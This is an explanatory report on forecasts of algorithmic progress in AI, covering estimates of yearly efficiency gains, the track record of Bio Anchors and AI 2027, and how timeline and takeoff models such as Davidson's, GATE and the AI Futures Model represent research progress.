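# Forecasts of future rates of algorithmic progress in AI

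## What does a forecast of algorithmic progress predict?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the yearly fall in the computing power that developers need to reach a fixed level of AI ability. It comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, not from faster chips or bigger budgets. Some writers call it software progress. Most estimates put the fall at several-fold a year, so an ability that only the richest companies can afford to train today becomes affordable to many others a few years later. A forecast of algorithmic progress predicts how fast this fall will continue.

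Forecasts of algorithmic progress help predict when AI systems will match human experts, because that depends partly on how capable a system a given stock of chips can produce. Governments need them too, because a rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power becomes less effective as models below that threshold become more capable. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI, describes a limiting case in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Controls on computing power would probably be unworkable at that point. The paper's estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3x to 60x a year, and that range reflects disagreement about the recent past rather than about the future.

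### Training compute, efficiency gain and effective compute

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The model's training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly. A year later, a second developer with a better recipe reaches 60% with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new recipe cuts the training compute needed for the same ability by a factor of 4, which is its efficiency gain. With the full 10²⁵ FLOP, the second developer could have trained a model that would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old recipe. That larger figure is the model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. Anson Ho sets out these definitions in *The least understood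 driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. If efficiency also grew 3x a year, effective compute would grow about 15x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) has a lower estimate, which combines yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware per dollar, 2.5x from rising investment and 3x from algorithms. Their product is 11.25x, which the paper rounds down to 10x. In that estimate, algorithms account for a little under half of the doublings in effective compute.

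If efficiency rises by a factor of m each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln m months. Efficiency that grows 3x a year therefore doubles every 7.6 months, 6x every 4.6 months, 10x every 3.6 months and 60x every 2 months. The compute needed halves in the same time, and authors quote either the doubling time or the halving time.

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually take the growth in ability, subtract the part that more training compute alone would have produced, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists infer productivity growth. In both methods, measurement errors end up in the remainder, so any mistake about compute or ability distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress.

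### Which efficiency, and whose?

Steven Byrnes opens the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) with three estimates for large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Their halving times are eight, six and seven and a half months. Byrnes argues that the estimates describe three unrelated things, although they seem to confirm one another. Two concern training, and the other concerns inference, which is the running of a finished model.

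Training efficiency and inference efficiency can diverge, since a developer can spend extra training compute on a small model so that every later answer takes less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute by about a factor of ten. A forecaster needs training efficiency to predict how good a model a given budget can produce, and inference efficiency to predict how many copies of it a given stock of chips can run.

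A second confusion does more damage. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain that lets the best model in the world become better. Catch-up progress lets later models match an old level cheaply. Latecomers have help that the leader lacks: they can copy ideas that someone else has shown to work, and they can train on the leading model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities. It does little for the leader, who has no better model to learn from. One sign of how quickly others follow is that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of model ability. (That lag reflects growth in compute as well as in efficiency,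 so it gives no yearly rate by itself.)

Progress at the frontier and progress in catching up can differ greatly, even within a single dataset. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and scale explained 80–90% of performance at the top. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Algorithms therefore seem to matter rather little at the frontier but a great deal for catching up. The frontier result is sensitive to its end point, GPT-4.5, which was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than the starting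 point, Llama 2 70B, was relative to other Meta models.

A forecast also depends on which stage of training it covers. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Developers then shape it in post-training with examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Most published estimates reflect pre-training, because companies disclose little about post-training compute. Leaving out post-training matters more now that it produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

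Last, the word "algorithmic" itself misleads, because the measured gain includes better data. Ho thinks data may account for the bulk of it. Byrnes offers a small worked case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $43,000, and seven years later a project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that the 600 breaks down as follows:

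- 6x from cheaper hardware
- 5x from better learning algorithms
- 2.5x from fitting the code to the chips
- 8x from better data

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they account for a 40x reduction over seven years, or about 1.7x a year, with data contributing the larger part. These figures are guesses about one very small model, by a writer who says they have no experience training LLMs. The distinction between algorithms and data still matters for a forecast, because new algorithms and purchased expert data could run out for different reasons.

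### The present rate

Forecasts of algorithmic progress usually start from a rate of 3x a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated this rate from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. By Ho's later account, an update of the data widened the interval to 1.5x to 64x. The team found no evidence that progress sped up or slowed down within the period, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The figure is best read as a record of past progress, since it stops before reasoning models and leaves out post-training.

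Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x a year. They first merged the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability score, C, and then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the ability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Among the leading models Δb was 0.297, and k was 0.168, which gives exp(1.77), or about 6.

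The uncertainty comes from k. A low k means that extra compute improves models only a little, so the recipe has to explain more of the improvement. Estimating k requires families of models that share a recipe and differ only in size. The estimate uses three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Taken separately, the generations imply algorithmic progress of 5x, 4x and 20x a year. Across all three, the range is from 1x, or no progress, to 50x.

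The main estimate for catch-up progress is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each ability level, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for low training compute. The median slope is 16x a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement is about 60x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

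*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) tracked the inference price of reaching a given benchmark score. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, prices fell 5x to 10x a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, the study kept only open-weight models, because competition holds their prices close to cost, and divided out the improvement in hardware. This left 3.2x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. When the same calculation includes every open-weight model in the sample, not just those that were the best value, it gives 0.85x, which means no measurable progress.

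In February 2026, Ho weighed most of this evidence and gave a best guess of 10x a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho admits that the number might be different on another day.

Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, has no later estimate of the yearly rate. Tadepalli's paper of October 2026 gives 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, but this is a weighted average of older results. Half the weight goes to the inference figure from Gundlach and colleagues. The rest is split equally among the 2024 language-model study, a study of image recognition, and a figure of only 1.1x a year that excludes scale-dependent innovations (methods whose gain grows with the compute used). The average includes neither the *Rosetta Stone* result nor Scher's. Because the February and October estimates average different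 things, the drop from 10x to 2.5x is not evidence of a slowdown.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate a year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%, updated data) | about 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training, leading models | about 6x | 1x–50x (across model families) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI (2025) | Training, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%, around a forecast of 20x) | 2–3 months |
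| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Inference, open-weight models | about 3x | 1.5x–6.8x (90%, science questions) | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess, February 2026) | All training | about 10x | 2x–50x (80%) | 3.6 months |
| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Pool of older estimates, half of it inference | about 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | 9 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the spread is legitimate because the rows estimate different quantities. The rest comes from thin data. Ho gives an example of how misleading a short window can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. One of Scher's ability levels yields 30,000x for much the same reason.

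The compute figures are uncertain because leading companies often keep them secret, leaving outsiders to estimate them. Searching for models with record-low compute will therefore also tend to turn up models whose compute outsiders have underestimated.

The 2024 study also treated all developers at a given date as equally efficient. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues find that, among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, and two models from the same company can differ by more than 40x. When they separate out these effects, the progress shared by all developers comes to 7.5x between the first and last parts of their sample, or about 3.4x a year over the roughly nineteen months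 between the midpoints of those periods. This is a useful check on the 3x figure because it allows for differences between developers.

Distillation also distorts the count. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute and leave out the teacher's, so the whole saving looks like an efficiency gain. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate in *Rosetta Stone*. That suits a question about the frontier, but it would remove much of what a study of catch-up is meant to measure. Training compute is also only part of the compute used for research and development. Final training runs took a minority of it at the three companies for which Epoch AI could make the comparison, so a tenfold fall in training compute need not make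 a model ten times cheaper to develop.

The evidence supports only a rough estimate of "several-fold a year." The sources that agree on this are also less independent than they look, because Ho is the first author of two of the papers and wrote the essay that weighs them, and Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Still, simple comparisons support a similar rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, far outscores GPT-3 of 2020 on a general knowledge test for the same training compute, from which Ho estimates progress of 2x to 5x a year. A forecaster could reasonably start anywhere from 3x to 10x a year for frontier progress, but 3x is probably too low for catch-up progress.

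### Steady, slowing or accelerating

Algorithmic progress may continue at its present rate, improving by the same multiple every year. It may slow because good ideas become harder to find, or because the compute that helps researchers find and exploit them stops growing. Or it may accelerate if AI systems take over the research and supply far more labour than human researchers could.

The table below gives figures for each case after five years. In the slowing case, each year has a quarter fewer doublings of efficiency than the year before, and in the accelerating case a quarter more. The quarter is illustrative.

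| Total efficiency gain after five years | Starting at 3x a year | Starting at 6x | Starting at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 29x | 240x | 1,100x |
| Steady | 240x | 7,800x | 100,000x |
| Accelerating | 8,200x | 2.4 million x | 160 million x |

On the steady path of 6x per year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in five years. On the slowing path, which also starts at 6x per year, it would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 30 times as much.

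The results vary as much across the columns as across the rows. Progress that starts at 6x and slows reaches about 240x, as does steady progress at 3x, while progress that starts at 10x and slows ends up well ahead of both. A forecaster who correctly predicts that the trend will hold can still be wrong by a factor of several hundred if they start from 3x when the true rate is 10x.

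## How accurate have past forecasts been?

The best-known quantitative forecast of algorithmic progress started from a rate that was far too low. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford to train one, given cheaper computing, larger budgets and better algorithms.

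### What Bio Anchors assumed

Cotra had no transformative system to measure, so she used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) describes her six comparisons, or anchors. The lowest estimate is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and the highest is the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Three others assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and differ in how much experience it needs, from seconds to years, before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. The sixth assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

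For each anchor, Cotra chose a weight, the time better algorithms would take to halve the compute needed, and a cap on the total gain by 2100. The last column, which is not from Cotra, shows how long progress of 3x a year would take to reach her cap.

| Anchor | Weight | Halving time | Cap on total gain | Time to cap at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 100x | 4.2 years |
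| Network, short horizon | 15% | 3 years | 100x | 4.2 years |
| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 1,000x | 6.3 years |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 2 years | 1,000x | 6.3 years |
| Network, long horizon | 20% | 2 years | 10,000x | 8.4 years |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 100,000x | 10.5 years |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The weighted average halving time is about 2.4 years. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

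Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six models released between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which is equivalent to a halving every 16 months. They also cited commercial software whose solving time for a standard set of optimisation problems, on fixed hardware, had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, but had not examined it in detail. She relied on a colleague's reading that it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

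Cotra then chose a slower rate than the image-recognition study had found. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but gains for a transformative system, which did not yet exist, would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that her estimate was rough, that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that she expected many readers to change the number.

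### Five years later

| Rate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, rounded to a halving every 2.5 years | 1.32x | 4x |
| Image recognition, a halving every 16 months | 1.68x | 13x |
| Language models, the usual 3x estimate | 3x | 243x |
| Leading models, the higher 6x estimate | 6x | 7,776x |

Cotra's forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 or about 1,900, depending on which estimate of recent progress is right. Most of the error came from using image recognition as the guide, and the rest came from Cotra's discount. If efficiency grew 3x a year, it doubled about eight times in five years. The undiscounted image-recognition rate gives fewer than four doublings over that period, and Cotra's rate gives two.

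Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argues that Cotra's anchors and her confidence in scaling have held up well, and that her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close. But he says her forecast date was wrong because she assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow by 30% a year, when it grew by 200%. He thinks her figure was too low because it was based on progress in matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier.

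Alexander estimates that effective compute grew 10.7x a year, compared with 3.6x in the forecasts. The 3.6x looks like a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the measured growth in compute alone. Cotra's long-run assumptions of 1.4x a year from spending, 1.3x from cheaper computing and 1.3x from algorithms multiply to about 2.5x. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* also gives 2.5x for the original version of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's. If 2.5x is right, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall and compute for the rest. This may overstate the error in Cotra's compute forecast, since she expected compute to grow faster before 2025 than after it.

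Alexander thinks that correcting the error in algorithmic progress alone would have brought Bio Anchors very close to present-day expectations. He cites John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives the original model's date as around 2040. But that update made another change to the model besides faster growth in inputs.

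The caps also complicate Alexander's claim. On the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, a halving every two years reaches the 1,000x cap by about 2040, well before the median date. A faster rate under the same cap would make early dates more likely but barely change the odds for 2050. To move the median much, Cotra would have had to raise the caps too. At 3x a year, progress since 2020 would already have used up the gains she allowed until 2100 on four of the six anchors.

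### Can the original number be defended?

Cotra's forecast was about the compute needed for a transformative system, and nobody can yet measure how fast that has fallen. The estimates of 3x and 6x come from language models and benchmarks, the kind of well-defined targets that she expected to overstate progress. Her reason for applying a discount therefore remains untested, even though the rate she applied it to was a poor guide to later progress.

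Developers also tune models to benchmarks. Anson Ho accepts in his essay for Epoch AI that this could overstate progress, but he lowers his estimate only slightly because some of the gains carry over to other work. Whitfill's objection about differences between developers could support Cotra's figure more strongly. If the true growth rate were nine times slower, 3x a year would fall to about 1.13x, which is below even her figure. That is the extreme case, though, and Mertens and colleagues still found about 3.4x after allowing for those differences. Cotra's original number could be right, but only if several doubtful corrections all lower the estimate by a lot.

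A different criticism, about the starting point, makes the forecast look worse. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander highlights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate, efficiency rises 256-fold in twenty years, nearly as much as the entire gap she was estimating. If the starting level isn't specific to 2020, even a correct rate of progress is of limited use.

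In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she now thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it would soon produce the remaining capabilities. She also raised her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold. None of her changes was simply a new halving time, but she argued that a better model would tie progress to research investment and would probably show faster progress.

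Professional forecasters at the time were even more cautious. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks (the XPT), the median "superforecaster" (someone with an exceptional record on other questions) gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' own inputs into Cotra's model and got about 35%.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains a forecast that erred in the opposite direction. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI tools would speed up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9, called the uplift. If researchers without AI help would raise efficiency 3x a year, an uplift of 1.9x would increase that to 3^1.9, or about 8x a year.

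*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scored AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that, averaged across categories, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple mean of all fifteen predictions gives 75%, but the authors preferred the lower number because seven of the predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Revenue was slightly ahead. AI 2027 had predicted that the best model would score 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the actual score was 74.5%.

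Software uplift was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start. A trial by the evaluation group METR, published after the scenario, found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The authors' new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the beginning of that year. One of them later wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project (2026) that the grade was arguably too harsh, since uplift had grown a good deal over the year from a lower base. Both the forecast and the outcome are the authors' own judgements, because nobody has a direct measure of uplift across the whole of AI research.

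Their forecasts have since moved back towards the scenario's dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters have done better on benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (January 2026) reviews predictions from 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

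| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents may not have seen. Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy in this exercise is weak evidence of who is right over the longer run.

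The respondents forecast revenue less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. The higher revenue is some evidence that benchmark gains reflect practical usefulness, since customers were paying for the companies' products, but revenue also depends on marketing and on how quickly businesses adopt a product.

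None of this tests efficiency forecasts. A benchmark score reflects training compute, algorithms, data and any special effort developers put into that benchmark, so a forecaster can predict the score correctly and still be wrong about every one of these factors. The AI Futures Project guesses, with wide uncertainty, that no company completed a training run in 2025 substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out that February. If so, that year's gains came from better training methods or from compute used in other ways, and the survey did not ask respondents to separate the two.

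Forecasts about AI more broadly have a mixed record. Of the 69 forecasts the annual State of AI Report made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which amounts to misjudging how easily others can catch up.

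### What the errors have in common

Past forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated uplift, and the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). In 2026, though, several forecasters found that they had been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra writes that the predictions she made about software engineering on January 14 already seemed much too conservative with ten months of the year left. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reverses an earlier expectation that effective compute, or something like it, would grow more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Wiblin describes finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened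 just as opinion swung back toward shorter ones.

More consistently, forecasts have started from wrong estimates of the present. Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI tools were already helping. Cotra also used a fixed rate for each anchor. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, had objected that using a single value instead of a range made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

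The sample is too small to show whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress. Bio Anchors is the only prominent forecast of efficiency itself that can be compared with five years of results. Davidson's model is not an independent second case because it built on Bio Anchors, and *AI 2027* tests efficiency only indirectly. The next direct test will be of Scher's forecast for catch-up progress, which covers a year that is only now ending. However, its range is so wide that a result inside it would be little evidence that the central figure of 20x was a good guess.

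## How do timeline and takeoff models represent algorithmic progress?

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and takeoff models estimate how fast it will improve from about then on. Both represent algorithmic progress with an equation. Bio Anchors used the simplest one, a fixed yearly rate, in which efficiency is multiplied by m each year and so by m^t after t years.

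A fixed rate is easy to compare with the data, but nothing else in the model can change it. In the model, efficiency grows just as fast whether companies double their research staff, halve it or hand the work to AI. Such a model can't help predict whether progress will slow down or speed up, because the modeller already assumed the answer when choosing m.

### The standard law of motion

Most later models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. Let A be software efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a given ability takes. Let E be research effort, the effective amount of labour that goes into better algorithms (some models count the compute for experiments too). Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

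dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the amount by which efficiency rises per unit of time. Forecasters usually want the proportional growth rate, g_A, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

g_A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the same effort produces growth that is 2^β times slower. If β is 0, a constant research staff could maintain the same percentage growth rate forever.

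The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If a company doubles its staff overnight, some of the new people will work on the same ideas as the old ones, or wait for their results. Progress speeds up by a factor of 2^λ, which is only 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

If effort stays constant, growth slows but never stops. Suppose efficiency starts out growing at 3x a year and β is 0.5. With constant effort, it grows about 14x in five years, compared with 243x if the initial rate had held.

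Now suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_E. The top of the fraction grows at λ × g_E and the bottom at β × g_A. Growth in efficiency is steady only when the two are equal, so

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E = r × g_E

The ratio r measures the returns to research effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1, efficiency grows as fast as effort. If r is 2 and effort doubles every year, efficiency quadruples every year.

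The long-run growth rate depends only on the ratio r, but the individual values of λ and β affect how quickly growth reaches that rate. A model with λ and β both set to 1 has the same r as a model with both set to 0.2, but it adjusts five times as fast to a change in hiring.

Under this law, if AI tools double research effort and then improve no further, efficiency growth jumps by a factor of 2^λ and gradually falls back to its old rate. Efficiency ends up permanently 2^r times higher than it would have been. The first *AI 2027* timelines model wrongly treated a lasting 2x speed-up in research as a lasting doubling of the growth rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the forecasters hadn't noticed they were assuming this.

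AI tools keep improving, partly because algorithms do, and modellers capture this by making E depend on A. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has a simple version, in which compute for experiments is constant and AI supplies all the research labour in proportion to A. The richer models differ mainly in what else they include in E.

### Davidson's model of the whole economy

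Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, placed this law inside the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the world economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's three production functions, which cover goods and services, chip research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute, and AI takes over more of the tasks in each as the largest training run grows.

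Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a professional would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He estimates that AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³² FLOP. Effective compute would therefore have to grow 10,000-fold during takeoff, though he thinks anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold is plausible.

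For software, he set r at 1.25 by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research spending, both of which were uncertain. He followed Cotra's cautious approach and assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields pointed to one or two years. He calls his estimate of spending growth shaky. A doubling time of 1.25 years for efficiency would have doubled r to 2.5.

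He assumes that human research effort on software grows 25% a year once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which happens in the model when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Efficiency then grows 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year, and doubles every 2.2 years, not counting any help from AI.

These models represent AI's help with research task by task. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this helps. Automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and, with Davidson's preferred setting and unlimited AI labour, by at most 1/(1−x)³. The boost is therefore 2x to 8x when AI does half of the tasks, and 4x to 64x when it does three quarters. In software research, limited compute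 for experiments can slow progress further.

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values. The table shows the median doubling time of software efficiency at several points before AI can do all cognitive tasks. The last column converts each doubling time into a yearly multiple.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Software doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
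| 10 | 2.9 years | 1.3x |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 1.3x |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.8x |
| 1 | 0.2 years | about 30x |

Actual progress of 3x a year is already faster than the median simulation's progress two years before full automation of cognitive work. It is more likely that Davidson started from too low a rate than that full automation is one or two years away. Elsewhere in the report, he remarks that software was already doubling about once a year. He estimated that a faster starting rate would bring his dates forward by two to five years.

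The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors gives for the same training requirements. The median takeoff, from 20% of tasks to 100%, lasted 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly later median date, 2045, and a slightly longer median takeoff, 3.6 years. A run with Davidson's best-guess values gives 2044, or about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. The date of around 2040 that others quote probably comes from this run.

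The training requirement affects these results most. When Davidson lowered its median from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. For the speed of takeoff, he ranks the size of the gap second, the penalty for parallel research (λ) third and software returns (r) fourth. So λ and r, which describe algorithmic progress, matter less in his model than the training requirement and the size of the gap, which are guesses about how hard the goal is.

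### GATE

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, using assumptions he calls "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates that growth within the model. Investors spend more on AI when the returns justify it, and adjustment costs limit how quickly they can expand. Algorithmic progress then depends partly on how profitable automation is. If AI earns little, research funding grows slowly, which slows efficiency gains.

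Otherwise GATE resembles Davidson's model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both estimate the training requirement by comparison with the brain, as Cotra did. Both split research on software and chips into many tasks and use the law of motion to turn research inputs into efficiency. GATE's median parameters give a date of 2034 for AI that can do almost everything people can. The nine-year difference from Davidson's date doesn't show how much the treatment of investment matters, because the models also differ in other ways.

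Users can change the parameters and turn on extra features, such as uncertainty among investors or research benefits that spill over to others. A drawback of the added detail is that the program's search for the best investment plan can go wrong. In its documentation, Epoch AI suggests changing the parameters slightly whenever a result looks strange, to see whether the result persists.

### The AI Futures Model

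The AI Futures Project published its second timelines model in December 2025. It uses the same law of motion, but it divides research effort into parts that can improve at different speeds:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimental work a company does, and taste is how much it learns from each experiment. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute.

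**Coding labour** comes from both people and AI. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI can't yet do limit overall progress. The model then raises total labour to the power λ, which is about 0.5.

**Experiment compute** has diminishing returns too, with an exponent of about 0.65. A company that doubles both its coding labour and its experiment compute therefore raises throughput by 1.4x to 1.6x. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace compute, and the modellers' median setting implies a value of about 0.87. When the elasticity is below 1, extra labour alone cannot raise throughput past a ceiling. The height of that ceiling is very uncertain, with the modellers' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour running from 2x to about 200x.

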